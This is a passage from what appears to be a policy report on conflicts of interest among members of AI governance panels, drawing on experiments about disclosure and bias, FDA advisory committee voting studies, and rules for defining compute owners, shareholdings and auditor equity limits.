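The panel is therefore right about 83% of the time, far more often than any single member.

Four better experts now replace four of the nine members. Each is right 80% of the time when using their own judgement, but half the time votes for an interest that all four share. When the correct answer serves that interest, each expert is right 90% of the time (half of 80% plus half of 100%). When the wrong answer serves it, each is right 40% of the time (half of 80% plus nothing). If both cases are equally likely, the experts are right 65% of the time on average, the same as the members they replaced.

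The majority still needs five correct votes, and the number it needs from the other five members depends on how many experts are right:

| Experts who are right | Chance when the interest favours the right answer | Chance when it favours the wrong answer | Correct votes needed from the other five | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65.6% | 2.6% | 1 | 99.5% |
| 3 | 29.2% | 15.4% | 2 | 94.6% |
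| 2 | 4.9% | 34.6% | 3 | 76.5% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 34.6% | 4 | 42.8% |
| 0 | 0.01% | 13.0% | 5 | 11.6% |

Multiplying each chance in the second column by the one in the last column and adding the results gives 96.7%. The same steps with the third column give 59.8%. The average of the two is 78.3%, so the panel is less accurate than before, although no individual member is. A majority corrects scattered mistakes, but the shared interest makes four members wrong at the same time.

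Compute owners would nearly always have an interest in clearing the model. The panel would then clear 97% of safe models but miss 40% of dangerous ones, while the independent panel would miss 17%. If one model in ten were dangerous, the panel's record would still look excellent, because it would be right 93% of the time, against 83% for the independent panel.

Other assumptions change the result considerably:

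| Panel | Right on average | Right when the shared interest points the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| Nine independent members | 83% | 83% |
| Four experts who each vote their interest half the time | 78% | 60% |
| The same experts, but all four vote their interest on the same occasions | 74% | 52% |
| Four experts who each vote their interest a quarter of the time | 87% | 79% |
| Four experts, two with an interest in each answer | 84% | Does not apply |
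| The five other members alone | 76% | 76% |
| The five alone, if hearing the experts makes each right 70% of the time | 84% | 84% |

The experts improve the average if they vote their interest less than about 38% of the time. Above that, excluding them helps if the body can find four independent replacements who are right 65% of the time. Without replacements, exclusion lowers the average slightly, from 78% to 76%, and mainly protects against the bad case. Balancing the interests works about as well as removing them, which fits Dewatripont and Tirole's argument. Letting the experts speak without voting also works about as well, if the others learn enough from them.

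These figures all assume that the independent members' mistakes are uncorrelated. Experts who trained in the same departments and read the same papers will often make the same mistakes, so a real panel of nine would gain less from its size than the 83% figure suggests. The calculation also depends on how often people vote according to their interests, which no experiment has measured for AI experts.

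### Bias that people do not notice

People may vote for their own interest without knowing it, although the calculation assumes that they choose to. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five hypothetical cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them to audit its accounts, and the other half read that they worked for an outside investor. After leaving out nine people at their own request, the researchers found that the company's auditors approved 29% of the accounts and the investor's auditors approved 21%.

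The difference is modest and only just statistically significant (p = 0.037). The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not significantly. But the imaginary employer was a weak influence, since it paid the auditors nothing, they never met it, and they did not have to justify their answers to it. The auditors also had reasons to be cautious, as the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after its conviction for obstructing justice.

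A second experiment by Moore and colleagues tested whether people could drop their bias when they were paid for accuracy. The 112 participants worked in groups of four, made up of a company's buyer, its seller and an agent for each. After advising their clients, the agents gave the researchers a private valuation, and earned an extra $3 if it fell within $3 million of the experts' figure of $14 million. On average, sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

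The researchers paid some agents a fixed fee, so those agents gained nothing from a high or low price, but acting for a client still shifted their estimates. This is a reason to worry about lobbyists, and about employees of AI companies who serve in a personal capacity, even if their pay does not depend on the vote. It is weaker evidence about cooling-off periods, because the agents switched roles within minutes, while a former employee may have had a year to become less partial to the company.

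If people underestimate their own bias this badly, they are poor judges of whether they have a conflict of interest, which is what the UN resolution asks candidates to decide. Doctors make a similar mistake. They consider drug companies' gifts less influential than patients do, according to research that *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reviews.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested how disclosure affects advice. They recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University to estimate the value of six jars of coins, worth between $10 and $27. Advisers examined each jar closely, knew it was worth between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggestion. Estimators read the suggestion and then saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators earned more for accurate estimates.

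In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate. In the other two they earned more when it was too high, and in one of these a note in large bold type told the estimator so. Cain's dissertation gives the results in detail:

| Average per jar | Advisers paid for accuracy | Paid for high estimates, undisclosed | Paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
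| Suggestion minus the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's error, up or down | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate strategically because they expect the recipient to discount their advice. Advisers may also feel morally licensed to exaggerate because the recipient has been warned and can look after themselves. The same three researchers examined both mechanisms in later studies, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

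Estimators discounted the advice slightly more after the warning, but the increase was not significant and was smaller than the extra exaggeration. In another experiment in the dissertation, 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the figure came from someone who wanted an artificially high or low answer. The misleading figures biased their answers as strongly as when the warning was vague or described the figures as random.

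In the coin experiment, the jars were worth $18.16 on average, and people who had no reason to exaggerate guessed too low. Exaggerated advice therefore often brought estimators closer to the true value, and discounting it often made their estimates less accurate. The average estimate in the disclosure group was almost exactly right, but the estimators did worse because their individual guesses were so scattered. The evidence that disclosure makes advisers exaggerate is thus stronger than the evidence that it harms the people they advise. Cain and colleagues designed a follow-up with 261 people and local house prices partly to avoid this problem.

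The first experiment in *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) replicated the main result with a different task. Ninety-seven advisers knew that a grid contained 409 filled dots and advised people who could see only a small corner of it. Advisers who had to reveal that they profited from high estimates exaggerated by 92 dots on average, compared with 29 for those who did not have to reveal it. This time the advisees' estimates were also less accurate with disclosure, averaging 100 dots too high compared with 14 without it.

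Disclosure reduced bias in other experiments, which Cain and Banker (2020) review in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*. In Koch and Schmidt's experiment, advisers could gain or lose a reputation over several rounds, and in Church and Kuang's, the people they advised could punish them. Cain and Banker object that these designs made lies unrealistically easy to spot. Advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, and many gave advice outside it. In Church and Kuang's experiment, once an investor chose to impose sanctions, the system automatically punished bad advisers, even if the investor did not know who had lied.

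Cain has a reputational stake in this dispute as an author of the original experiments, although the article reports no conflicts. The objection is still a good one for AI, because a panel member's judgment that a model is probably safe rarely falls outside any agreed range, and colleagues may never learn the true answer. But the conflicting results also suggest that disclosure works better where the body can check forecasts later and tell members how well they did.

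### The pressure on colleagues

Declaring a conflict of interest also affects the people who hear the declaration. For *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh. Half of them advised a stranger on which of two dice to roll for prizes. Die A had better prizes, and 98% of people in a trial run preferred it. Most of the advisers could win something only if the stranger chose die B.

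The share of strangers who chose die B rose from 42% when advisers kept quiet about this conflict to 76% when they had to disclose it. Strangers who were told of the conflict trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice. But they felt uncomfortable turning the adviser down, because both sides knew about the prize and the advice now came across as a request for a favour.

The effect persisted with larger prizes. When the top prize was $50, disclosure raised the share of participants who chose the worse die from 30% to 75%. Most of the 124 participants were students.

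Two later experiments tested ways to relieve the pressure:

- With 252 people, the researchers varied who disclosed the conflict. When the adviser did it, 77% chose the worse die. When a note from the researchers did it and the adviser knew about the note, 60% did. When the adviser did not know, the figure was 43%, close to the 42% in the first experiment without any disclosure.
- With 278 people, they varied privacy. Among people whose adviser had disclosed a conflict and recommended the worse die, 88% chose it in front of the adviser. Only 50% stayed with it when they could reconsider alone. Of those who decided alone from the start, 59% chose it, against 15% when there was no disclosure.

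These results favour the EU's arrangement, in which the secretariat publishes the declarations, over one in which members announce their interests to colleagues in person. They also favour a secret ballot, which keeps the shareholder from seeing how colleagues vote, though it also keeps the public from seeing how the shareholder voted.

In *Insinuation Anxiety* (2018), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in four experiments that when an adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, people worried that rejecting the advice would seem like an accusation of bias. This happened with non-financial conflicts too. Members of a panel work together for years, so they have more reason than strangers to avoid offence. However, their position differs somewhat from that of a patient or a client, because scientists contradict one another as part of the job, and a colleague with relevant expertise can reject the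 advice on its merits without mentioning the conflict.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make an adviser more persuasive. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that readers treated a blogger's disclosure as a sign of expertise unless they stopped to think about it. Declaring that a member consults for a leading AI developer could easily have the same effect. But in six experiments with 1,766 people, Sah and Feiler (2020) found that disclosure damaged people's view of advisers even when the advice was good. A body that relies on disclosure therefore risks deferring too much to conflicted members and also giving too little attention to their sound advice.

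### When members can avoid the conflict

In all of these experiments the researchers imposed the conflict, but in their second experiment Sah and Loewenstein let 101 advisers choose between a payment for accurate estimates and a larger one for estimates that were far too high. The conflicted payment was chosen by 63% of advisers when the choice would remain secret and 33% when they would have to disclose it. The share of people who then estimated the number of dots correctly was 14% under secrecy and 35% under disclosure.

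A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, gave similar results. When nothing was disclosed, 39% of advisers accepted the conflicted payment, compared with 16% when disclosure was compulsory and 24% when it was voluntary. Every adviser in the voluntary group who turned the payment down disclosed that they had.

Disclosure worked in these experiments by changing which advisers had a conflict, not by making conflicted advisers less biased. In the third experiment, advisers who took the conflicted payment exaggerated by 146 dots when they had to disclose it and by 144 when they did not.

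This matters for the choice between disclosure and exclusion. A professor can sell €12,000 of shares or turn down a consultancy, and may well do so if journalists can read the declaration. Disclosure deters members only if other people can see it, so the UN panel's unpublished declarations are probably a weaker deterrent than the EU's public ones. The founder of a cloud company is unlikely to give up the business, so disclosure would work as it did in the earlier experiments, where it did no good and often did harm. The realistic alternatives are to take away the founder's vote or accept the bias.

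Sah and Loewenstein cite evidence from outside the laboratory. Drug companies' marketing spending in the District of Columbia, including gifts to doctors, fell between 2007 and 2010 after disclosure became compulsory. It is unclear from the figures whether doctors refused the gifts or companies stopped offering them.

### From paid games to votes

Participants in these experiments could gain a few dollars, whereas a vote on an AI model could change a company's value by billions. Higher stakes could make people more careful or more biased. Sah and colleagues cite studies of bargaining and giving in which behaviour barely changed when the sums rose tenfold or equalled several months' pay. They also cite one in which large sums mattered. None of these studies involved a career, a professional reputation or a future job with the company concerned.

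The disclosure experiments also did not test group decisions, which is a larger gap. One adviser influenced one person, who decided alone. No colleague challenged the advice, nobody had a rival source of information, and the adviser had no vote. Discussion among 60 experts might expose a slanted argument, or the experts might defer to the member making it if that member knows the hardware best. Voting records from medicines regulators are closer to how a governance body decides, although they also have problems.

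The experiments mostly don't apply to diplomats, who vote as their governments instruct. The nine-member calculation can represent such votes by having the four interested members always vote their interest, so that their expertise has no effect. The panel is then right 56% of the time on average. When the shared interest favors the wrong answer, the panel is right 12% of the time, because all five other members must vote correctly for a majority.

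## Voting records of members with financial ties

Most of the evidence on how experts with declared ties vote comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency has more than 30 advisory committees of outside experts, which often vote on whether it should approve a drug, but the agency makes the final decision. Members report their financial interests on a confidential form before each meeting. If staff find a conflict, they either recuse the member or seek a waiver, according to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a review by the audit office of the US Congress. The FDA also publishes meeting transcripts, so researchers can compare the ties that officials announced with members' votes.

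### A recount without the conflicted members

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns* (Lurie et al., 2006) examines the transcripts of all 221 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2001 to 2004. At least one voting participant had a declared conflict at 73% of the meetings, but the transcripts record only 22 recusals. The analysis of votes covers one question from each of the 76 meetings that held a yes-or-no vote about a specific drug.

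Removing the conflicted members' votes did not change the outcome at any of the 76 meetings. Without members who had a tie to any affected company, the margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at 8, and stayed the same at 4. Much of this shift may be due to there being fewer votes to count, rather than to bias. If a committee votes 12–0 for a drug and three conflicted members are removed, the margin falls from 12 to 9 even though everyone agreed. Up to half of the votes in this part of the study were unanimously in favour.

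A better test compares members at the same meeting and leaves out unanimous votes:

| Member's tie | Meetings | Likelihood of voting for the drug, relative to members without the tie | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the drug's maker | 11 | 0.74 | 0.39 to 1.39 |
| To a competitor | 18 | 1.20 | 1.12 to 1.28 |
| To either | 23 | 1.10 | 1.03 to 1.17 |

A figure of 1.10 means that if 60% of the other members voted for a drug, 66% of those with ties did. Eleven meetings are too few to show much about ties to the drug's maker. Oddly, members with ties to a rival company were more likely to support a product that could take that company's customers.

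The FDA concluded that members tend to vote against their financial interests. It commissioned a follow-up, *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (2009), from Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, who added medical devices, biological products and meetings up to early 2008. They found no evidence that a financial interest increases votes in favour of that interest. Lurie and colleagues had suggested another explanation, that a tie to any drug company may indicate a favourable attitude towards the whole industry. If they are right, a rule that excludes only people with ties to the company under review would miss many of the members who favour it.

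Both sides had a stake in the dispute. The FDA was defending its own committees, and Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the agency over disclosure. Lurie testified to the FDA in 2024 for another consumer group, CSPI, calling the relationship "small" and urging the agency to keep holding votes.

A small average effect can still decide an important vote. Lurie and colleagues cite a 2005 meeting on the risks of three painkillers of the same type. Members who had received consulting fees from at least one of the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, while members without conflicts cast 56% of theirs for the drugs. If the conflicted members had not voted, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. The meeting is not among the 76 because it took place after the study period.

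### Ties to one company or to several

Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, had far more data: 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 drug committee meetings between 1997 and 2011. The study separates members with ties only to the sponsor, the company seeking approval, from members with ties to the sponsor and its competitors. The last column converts each odds ratio into a percentage, for a question on which members without ties split evenly:

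| Member's tie | Odds ratio for a pro-sponsor vote | p-value | Share voting for the sponsor if members without ties split 50–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 | 60% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 54% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 83% |

FDA advisory committee members who owned shares only in the sponsor, or gave paid talks only for it, tended to vote more favourably. Members who received honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to support the sponsor than members with no ties, according to Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014).

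One plausible reason is that payments from rival companies partly cancel out, since approval helps one of the member's funders at the expense of another. An adviser to a single company may also feel more loyal to it. But the contrast is uncertain because the p-values imply wide margins of error. If the two estimates are independent, a gap as large as the one between 1.49 and 1.16 would arise by chance about 40% of the time.

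An AI expert may receive money from several rival laboratories. A rule that counted ties would treat a professor with grants from three laboratories as a worse case than someone who advises only one. The FDA's record suggests that the adviser is the worse case when the vote is on that laboratory's model.

However, rival payments cancel out only when the vote helps some funders and hurts others. A cap on the size of training runs would hurt all three laboratories, so each of the professor's ties would be a reason to oppose it. The painkiller meeting was such a case, because the committee was judging competing products together. A compute owner who rents hardware to every laboratory would have a similar interest in nearly every vote. A rule that treated multiple ties as safe would also give experts a reason to take on more of them.

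### After Congress limited waivers

In 2007 Congress capped the number of waivers that the FDA could grant to let people with financial conflicts serve on its advisory committees, and it removed the cap in 2012. *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found that after Congress had in effect excluded members with financial conflicts, the committees' average expertise fell sharply and members voted for approval more often. The paper also found little significant evidence that members vote for their own financial interests. Expertise and links to advocacy groups were better predictors of how they voted.

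This is the closest the FDA's record comes to a test of exclusion, and the result is the opposite of what supporters of stricter rules would expect. But it compares two periods, and the committees may have considered different kinds of drugs in each. The loss of expertise may also have been avoidable. Lurie and colleagues point out that 7 of the 16 committees they studied already kept their conflict rates at or below 20%, though they did not measure whether those committees had less expertise.

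An AI body would probably have a harder time recruiting replacements, because few people have worked on the most advanced models. Without replacements, full exclusion slightly lowered average accuracy in the nine-member example.

### Guidelines, reports and opinion pieces

Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020) looked beyond the FDA in *Conflicts of interest in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces, and narrative reviews*. They combined studies that compared recommendations by people with and without financial conflicts. A risk ratio above 1 means that documents with conflicts recommended the drug or device more often:

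| Type of document | Documents analysed | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four together | | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

The interval for each document type includes 1, so no single type gives clear evidence of a difference. The combined estimate does, but the reviewers had not planned that analysis in advance. They also warn that 15 of their 21 studies compared documents that may differ in other ways, such as the drugs they cover. They still conclude that financial conflicts are associated with favourable recommendations, and advise readers to prefer guidelines, opinion pieces and reviews by people without such conflicts. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical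 practice guideline* is more cautious, treating the influence of conflicts on guidelines as uncertain. A modest association seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

The review found only one study of non-financial interests. Guidelines with radiologists among their authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine breast cancer screening, but this estimate is based on only 12 guidelines and its interval runs from 0.92 to 4.77. The evidence is therefore limited on an issue that matters a great deal for AI panels, whose members may have built careers on a view about how dangerous AI is.

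Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand later reviewed 18 studies of FDA committees in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and described the evidence on members' votes as mixed. The evidence on members of the public who speak at the meetings is much stronger. Speakers with financial conflicts had between 3.0 and 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony. Companies probably influence who speaks, since Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a sponsor had flown a speaker to a meeting.

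### What voting records can miss

Companies are likely to choose advisers who already believe in their product. Such scientists might have voted for the drug without the fee, which could explain much of the advisory-board result. Divestment may help if the payment changes the member's opinion, but a member who already held that opinion will vote the same way after resigning from the advisory board. Exclusion would change the vote count, but only by removing people whose views a company found attractive. On an AI panel, it could remove researchers who sincerely think that current models are safe, because laboratories like to hire them.

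*Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) notes that companies may hire the people who know most. The studies by Lurie and colleagues and by Pham-Kanter measure whether members favoured a drug, not whether they were right about it. A member with ties who votes yes more often could be biased, better informed or both.

Undeclared ties make the measured effect smaller, because researchers count members who don't declare a tie as having none. Suppose 70% of members with ties vote for a drug and 60% of members without ties do. If a quarter of the members counted as having no ties have undeclared ones and vote like the first group, the figure for those counted as having none rises to 62.5%, and the measured gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 7.5. Lurie and colleagues asked for the confidential forms to check what the transcripts left out, but the FDA refused. According to GAO, the agency still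 relies on what members declare and does not check other sources. Payments that arrive after the vote do not appear in the data.

The most serious conflicts are also missing from the voting data. When Lurie and colleagues wrote, the FDA automatically excluded anyone who had more than $100,000 invested in an affected company. The data therefore show how people with small and moderate interests vote, but include nobody with a stake like a cloud company founder's, which could influence votes much more.

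A member with a conflict of interest can influence a decision without voting differently from the rest of the committee. If that member persuades everyone else, comparing the votes of conflicted and other members shows no difference. Recounting the votes without conflicted members has the same weakness, because it assumes that the others would have voted the same way without hearing them. Lurie and colleagues partly addressed this by checking whether committees with more conflicts were more favourable to drugs. They found no relationship, but a sample of 76 meetings would reveal only a fairly strong one. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) report in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA itself has said a member's "main impact" is the contribution to the discussion.

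### The FDA's 2025 limit on company employees

In April 2025 the FDA announced that it would restrict employees of the companies it regulates from serving as official members of its committees, "where statutorily allowed". Its commissioner, Martin Makary, said the scientific evaluation of products should be independent and industry seats looked like "a cozy relationship". He also said public trust was at an all-time low. Employees may still attend meetings and present their views, and the agency can make an exception in the rare case that only a company employee has the necessary expertise.

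The policy takes away few votes, if any, because the industry representatives on these committees could not vote. They represented drug or device makers in general and were not subject to the conflict-of-interest rules for other members. The FDA was already letting interested parties speak but not vote, and the new policy moves towards full exclusion.

Excluding industry representatives mainly deprives FDA advisory committees of information. Genevieve Kanter, who wrote the 2014 study, told BioSpace for *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won't 'Move the Needle Much'* that the representatives could explain practical constraints, such as manufacturing and supply problems, which the sponsor usually can't raise unless a member asks. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told the same outlet that the representatives had little influence on the outcome, but that their presence looked "jarring".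 The exclusion may therefore improve public trust without changing any recommendation.

Critics raised three main objections:

- The law limits what the policy can do. A 1997 act requires an industry representative on some committees, including those that advise on the approval of new drugs.
- The policy does not address the scientific members' own ties to companies. Kanter called these the central and perhaps more difficult problem.
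- It could make the committees worse. One researcher feared that the FDA would appoint less qualified people who agreed with the administration, while another expert dismissed the policy as "an announcement of nothing", according to Inside Health Policy's *In Vague Announcement, FDA Says It Will Cut Ad Comm Conflicts* (2025).

The FDA also promised to give patients and caregivers a larger role, but they can have industry ties too. Kanter and Mankowitz examined 234 committee meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that received money from drug companies. At 11%, the group's donors included the sponsor of the drug under review. Unlike the industry representatives, these members can vote and can decide a close result. An AI body that replaced company delegates with charity representatives would need to check the charities'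 funding for similar ties.

Little is known about the policy's effects. Makary resigned in May 2026 (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). In September the FDA (2026) began searching nationally for consumer representatives and for scientific experts to serve as voting members.

The 2025 limit on employees of regulated companies would not necessarily apply to experts who promote a product. In July 2026, a committee considered whether pharmacies could make custom medicines from certain peptides, unapproved drugs that are popular with wellness influencers. Its members included experts who promote peptides, as Perrone (2026) reported in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*. A narrow majority recommended allowing four of the peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence that they are safe and effective, according to Fidler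 (2026) in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*.

### Studying votes in AI bodies

Researchers could repeat these studies for AI only if they could match members' interests to their votes. The UN's AI panel publishes neither. The EU's Scientific Panel must publish members' interests, but it could vote by secret ballot to protect members from pressure by a conflicted colleague. Releasing the votes some years later would preserve most of that protection and most of the votes' value to researchers.

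Countries cast the votes in the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, so a study of financial ties would need to trace which companies' employees helped decide each country's position.

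## Private compute owners: definitions and cases

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks purchases of AI chips. Google is the largest owner, with around a quarter of all the computing power sold since 2022 (Epoch AI, *Who owns the world's compute?*).

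The companies that build the leading models are often not the ones that own the hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The table counts computing power in H100-equivalents, which convert every chip into the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed:

| Developer | Computing power used, December 2025 | 90% interval | Main owners of the hardware |
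|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | SpaceX, in part with outside investors |

These figures are good enough to show that ownership is concentrated, but they would be a poor basis for a legal rule. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* draws on company disclosures and analysts' estimates, and it assigns ownership informally, without strict legal or financial criteria. A company near the limit could dispute its figure, so a governance body would need companies to declare their own hardware.

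### Owning or renting the hardware

The simplest rule would exclude anyone who owns more than a set amount of AI hardware, or who runs a company that does. A fixed limit would soon be out of date. A limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have picked out a leading developer at the end of 2023, when OpenAI used about 103,000, but two years later OpenAI used 17 times that limit. A limit of, say, 1% of the world total would keep pace with growth, although somebody would have to estimate the total every year.

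This rule would wrongly exclude the head of a charity that owns a large cluster and gives universities free time on it, because the charity earns nothing from the hardware. It would wrongly admit Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, because Anthropic rents nearly all of its computing power. It might also wrongly admit Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the big owners, because Epoch AI leaves Nvidia's unsold stock out of its ownership figures.

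If the rule counted leased hardware, it would cover OpenAI and Anthropic. It would then need a minimum lease length to avoid wrongly excluding the founder of a small medical company who once rented a large cluster for two weeks. It would still miss an investor who owns part of a data centre but neither runs nor rents it. Outside investors or developers co-own some of the data centres xAI built before SpaceX bought the company, and will co-own Meta's planned Hyperion site. Lenders have a similar interest when they accept a data centre as collateral, since a fall in its value makes the loan less secure.

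Companies that own compute and companies that rent it do not always have the same interests. If a panel restricts one of Anthropic's models, Amazon can rent the chips that ran it to another customer, but Anthropic can't easily replace the model. A cap on all large training runs would hurt both companies. A body that votes on individual models therefore has more reason to exclude renters than owners, while a body that sets general limits has reason to treat them alike.

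### Working for an owner

Employment is easier to check than hardware, and the EU's Scientific Panel already excludes employees of AI providers. But the largest compute owners also run shops, clinics and advertising businesses. A rule against all their employees would wrongly exclude a doctor at one of Amazon's clinics who owns no shares in the company. That mistake may be smaller than it looks, because agents paid a fixed fee in Moore and colleagues' experiment still favoured their clients.

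American rules for federal officials offer a useful model for handling relatives' interests. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) allows a government lawyer to work on a case against a company that employs the lawyer's spouse, if the spouse earns a fixed salary, owns no shares in the company and works in a division not involved in the case. The lawyer must still consider whether others would question his or her impartiality.

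A rule that excluded only current employees would wrongly admit a researcher who left Google last month and kept a large block of shares. Under the American rules, whether a former employee has a conflict depends on what they can still gain. In one of the rules' examples, an engineer at the Environmental Protection Agency inspects a former employer that owes him a pension of $500 a month. He has no disqualifying interest, because his inspections will not affect the company's ability to pay. The researcher's shares are different because their value could change on the day of the vote.

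### Holding shares, options or fund units

The American rules interpret a criminal statute, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code. It bars federal officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in a "particular matter" that will have a direct and predictable effect on their financial interests. The interests of certain relatives and affiliated organisations count too. The law also applies to special government employees, temporary officials who serve up to 130 days a year.

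A particular matter must focus on specific people or a distinct class of people. A regulation that applies only to meat-packing plants qualifies, but a safety rule for all employers does not. A cap on the largest training runs would affect only a few companies, so it resembles the meat-packing regulation. Most of a yearly report on AI's effects on society, like the UN panel's, would probably be too general to qualify. The same distinction would let an AI body exclude shareholders from some votes without barring them from serving.

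The statute has no minimum amount, so the government has added exemptions for small interests. The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the limit for publicly traded shares from $5,000 to $15,000. The EU panel's limit of €10,000 is similar, but an EU applicant who exceeds it only has to declare the interest, while an American official over the limit has to stay out of the matter or get a waiver.

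The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* also allows officials to hold up to $50,000 in sector funds, which concentrate on one industry, and any amount in diversified funds.

These exemptions would produce odd results on an AI panel. Suppose one member has $16,000 of Oracle shares, and another has $2 million in a fund that tracks the American stock market. If the five big compute owners make up a fifth of the fund, the second member has $400,000 invested in them. Yet only the first member would have to stay out of a vote on Oracle's data centres. A fund counts as diversified if it has no stated policy of concentrating on one industry, even if technology companies have come to dominate it.

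The exemption is reasonable because the second member also has $1.6 million in companies that might suffer if an AI system caused serious harm, which brings this member's interests closer to the public's. This defence is stronger for banks and airlines than for other technology companies. A panel could reduce the problem by asking members with very large fund holdings to declare them.

Options need separate treatment. A member with an option to buy 1,000 shares at $90 could make $10,000 if the shares now trade at $100, which is below the American limit. If the shares rise by a fifth to $120, the gain triples to $30,000. A limit on the option's present value would wrongly admit this member, so counting the full $100,000 of shares behind the option would be safer. The American definition of a security lists stocks, bonds and partnership interests but not options, so the share exemption does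 not appear to cover them. If so, the rule would wrongly exclude someone whose old options are nearly worthless.

### Equity limits for AI auditors

Evaluators of AI companies face the same problem. Stosz and colleagues recommended in 2025 that evaluators stay out of any assessment of a company in which they or their immediate family hold direct equity. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues endorse that limit in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). The limit has no minimum value, so a single share would bar an evaluator from assessing that company.

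*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a looser rule. Lead auditors would hold no direct equity in the company they audit and would disclose indirect interests, such as fund units. Other team members could hold equity if they disclosed it. Many "frontier AI experts hold equity in frontier AI companies", and excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors. The proposal gives no figure for how many experts hold equity, so it's hard to judge how much expertise a stricter rule would exclude.

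Brundage and colleagues note that former employees of unlisted companies may be unable to sell their shares at short notice. These people could be invaluable to a panel and still have most of their wealth in one laboratory. The proposal would let recent employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task when a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people.

The EU panel could copy part of this arrangement by requiring the rapporteur who leads a task to hold no equity in the company concerned and the two contributors to disclose theirs. But the comparison with auditors does not hold when the panel votes on an alert. Every member's vote counts equally, so the panel has no equivalent of the assistant auditor, who has less power than the lead and whose shareholding therefore matters less.

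### Grants and computing credits

Academics who have never worked for a compute owner may still depend on one. AI research relies heavily on industry money, as Oweke points out, and some of that support comes as free use of a company's hardware. A ban on anyone who has accepted such support would wrongly exclude a doctoral student who once used €200 of free credits. It would probably also exclude many of the professors a panel would want.

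A panel could borrow a numerical threshold from auditing. Rules in other industries often treat a client as a threat to an audit firm's independence if it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's yearly fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that these limits suit AI, because there are so few frontier companies that auditors may find it difficult to stay below them.

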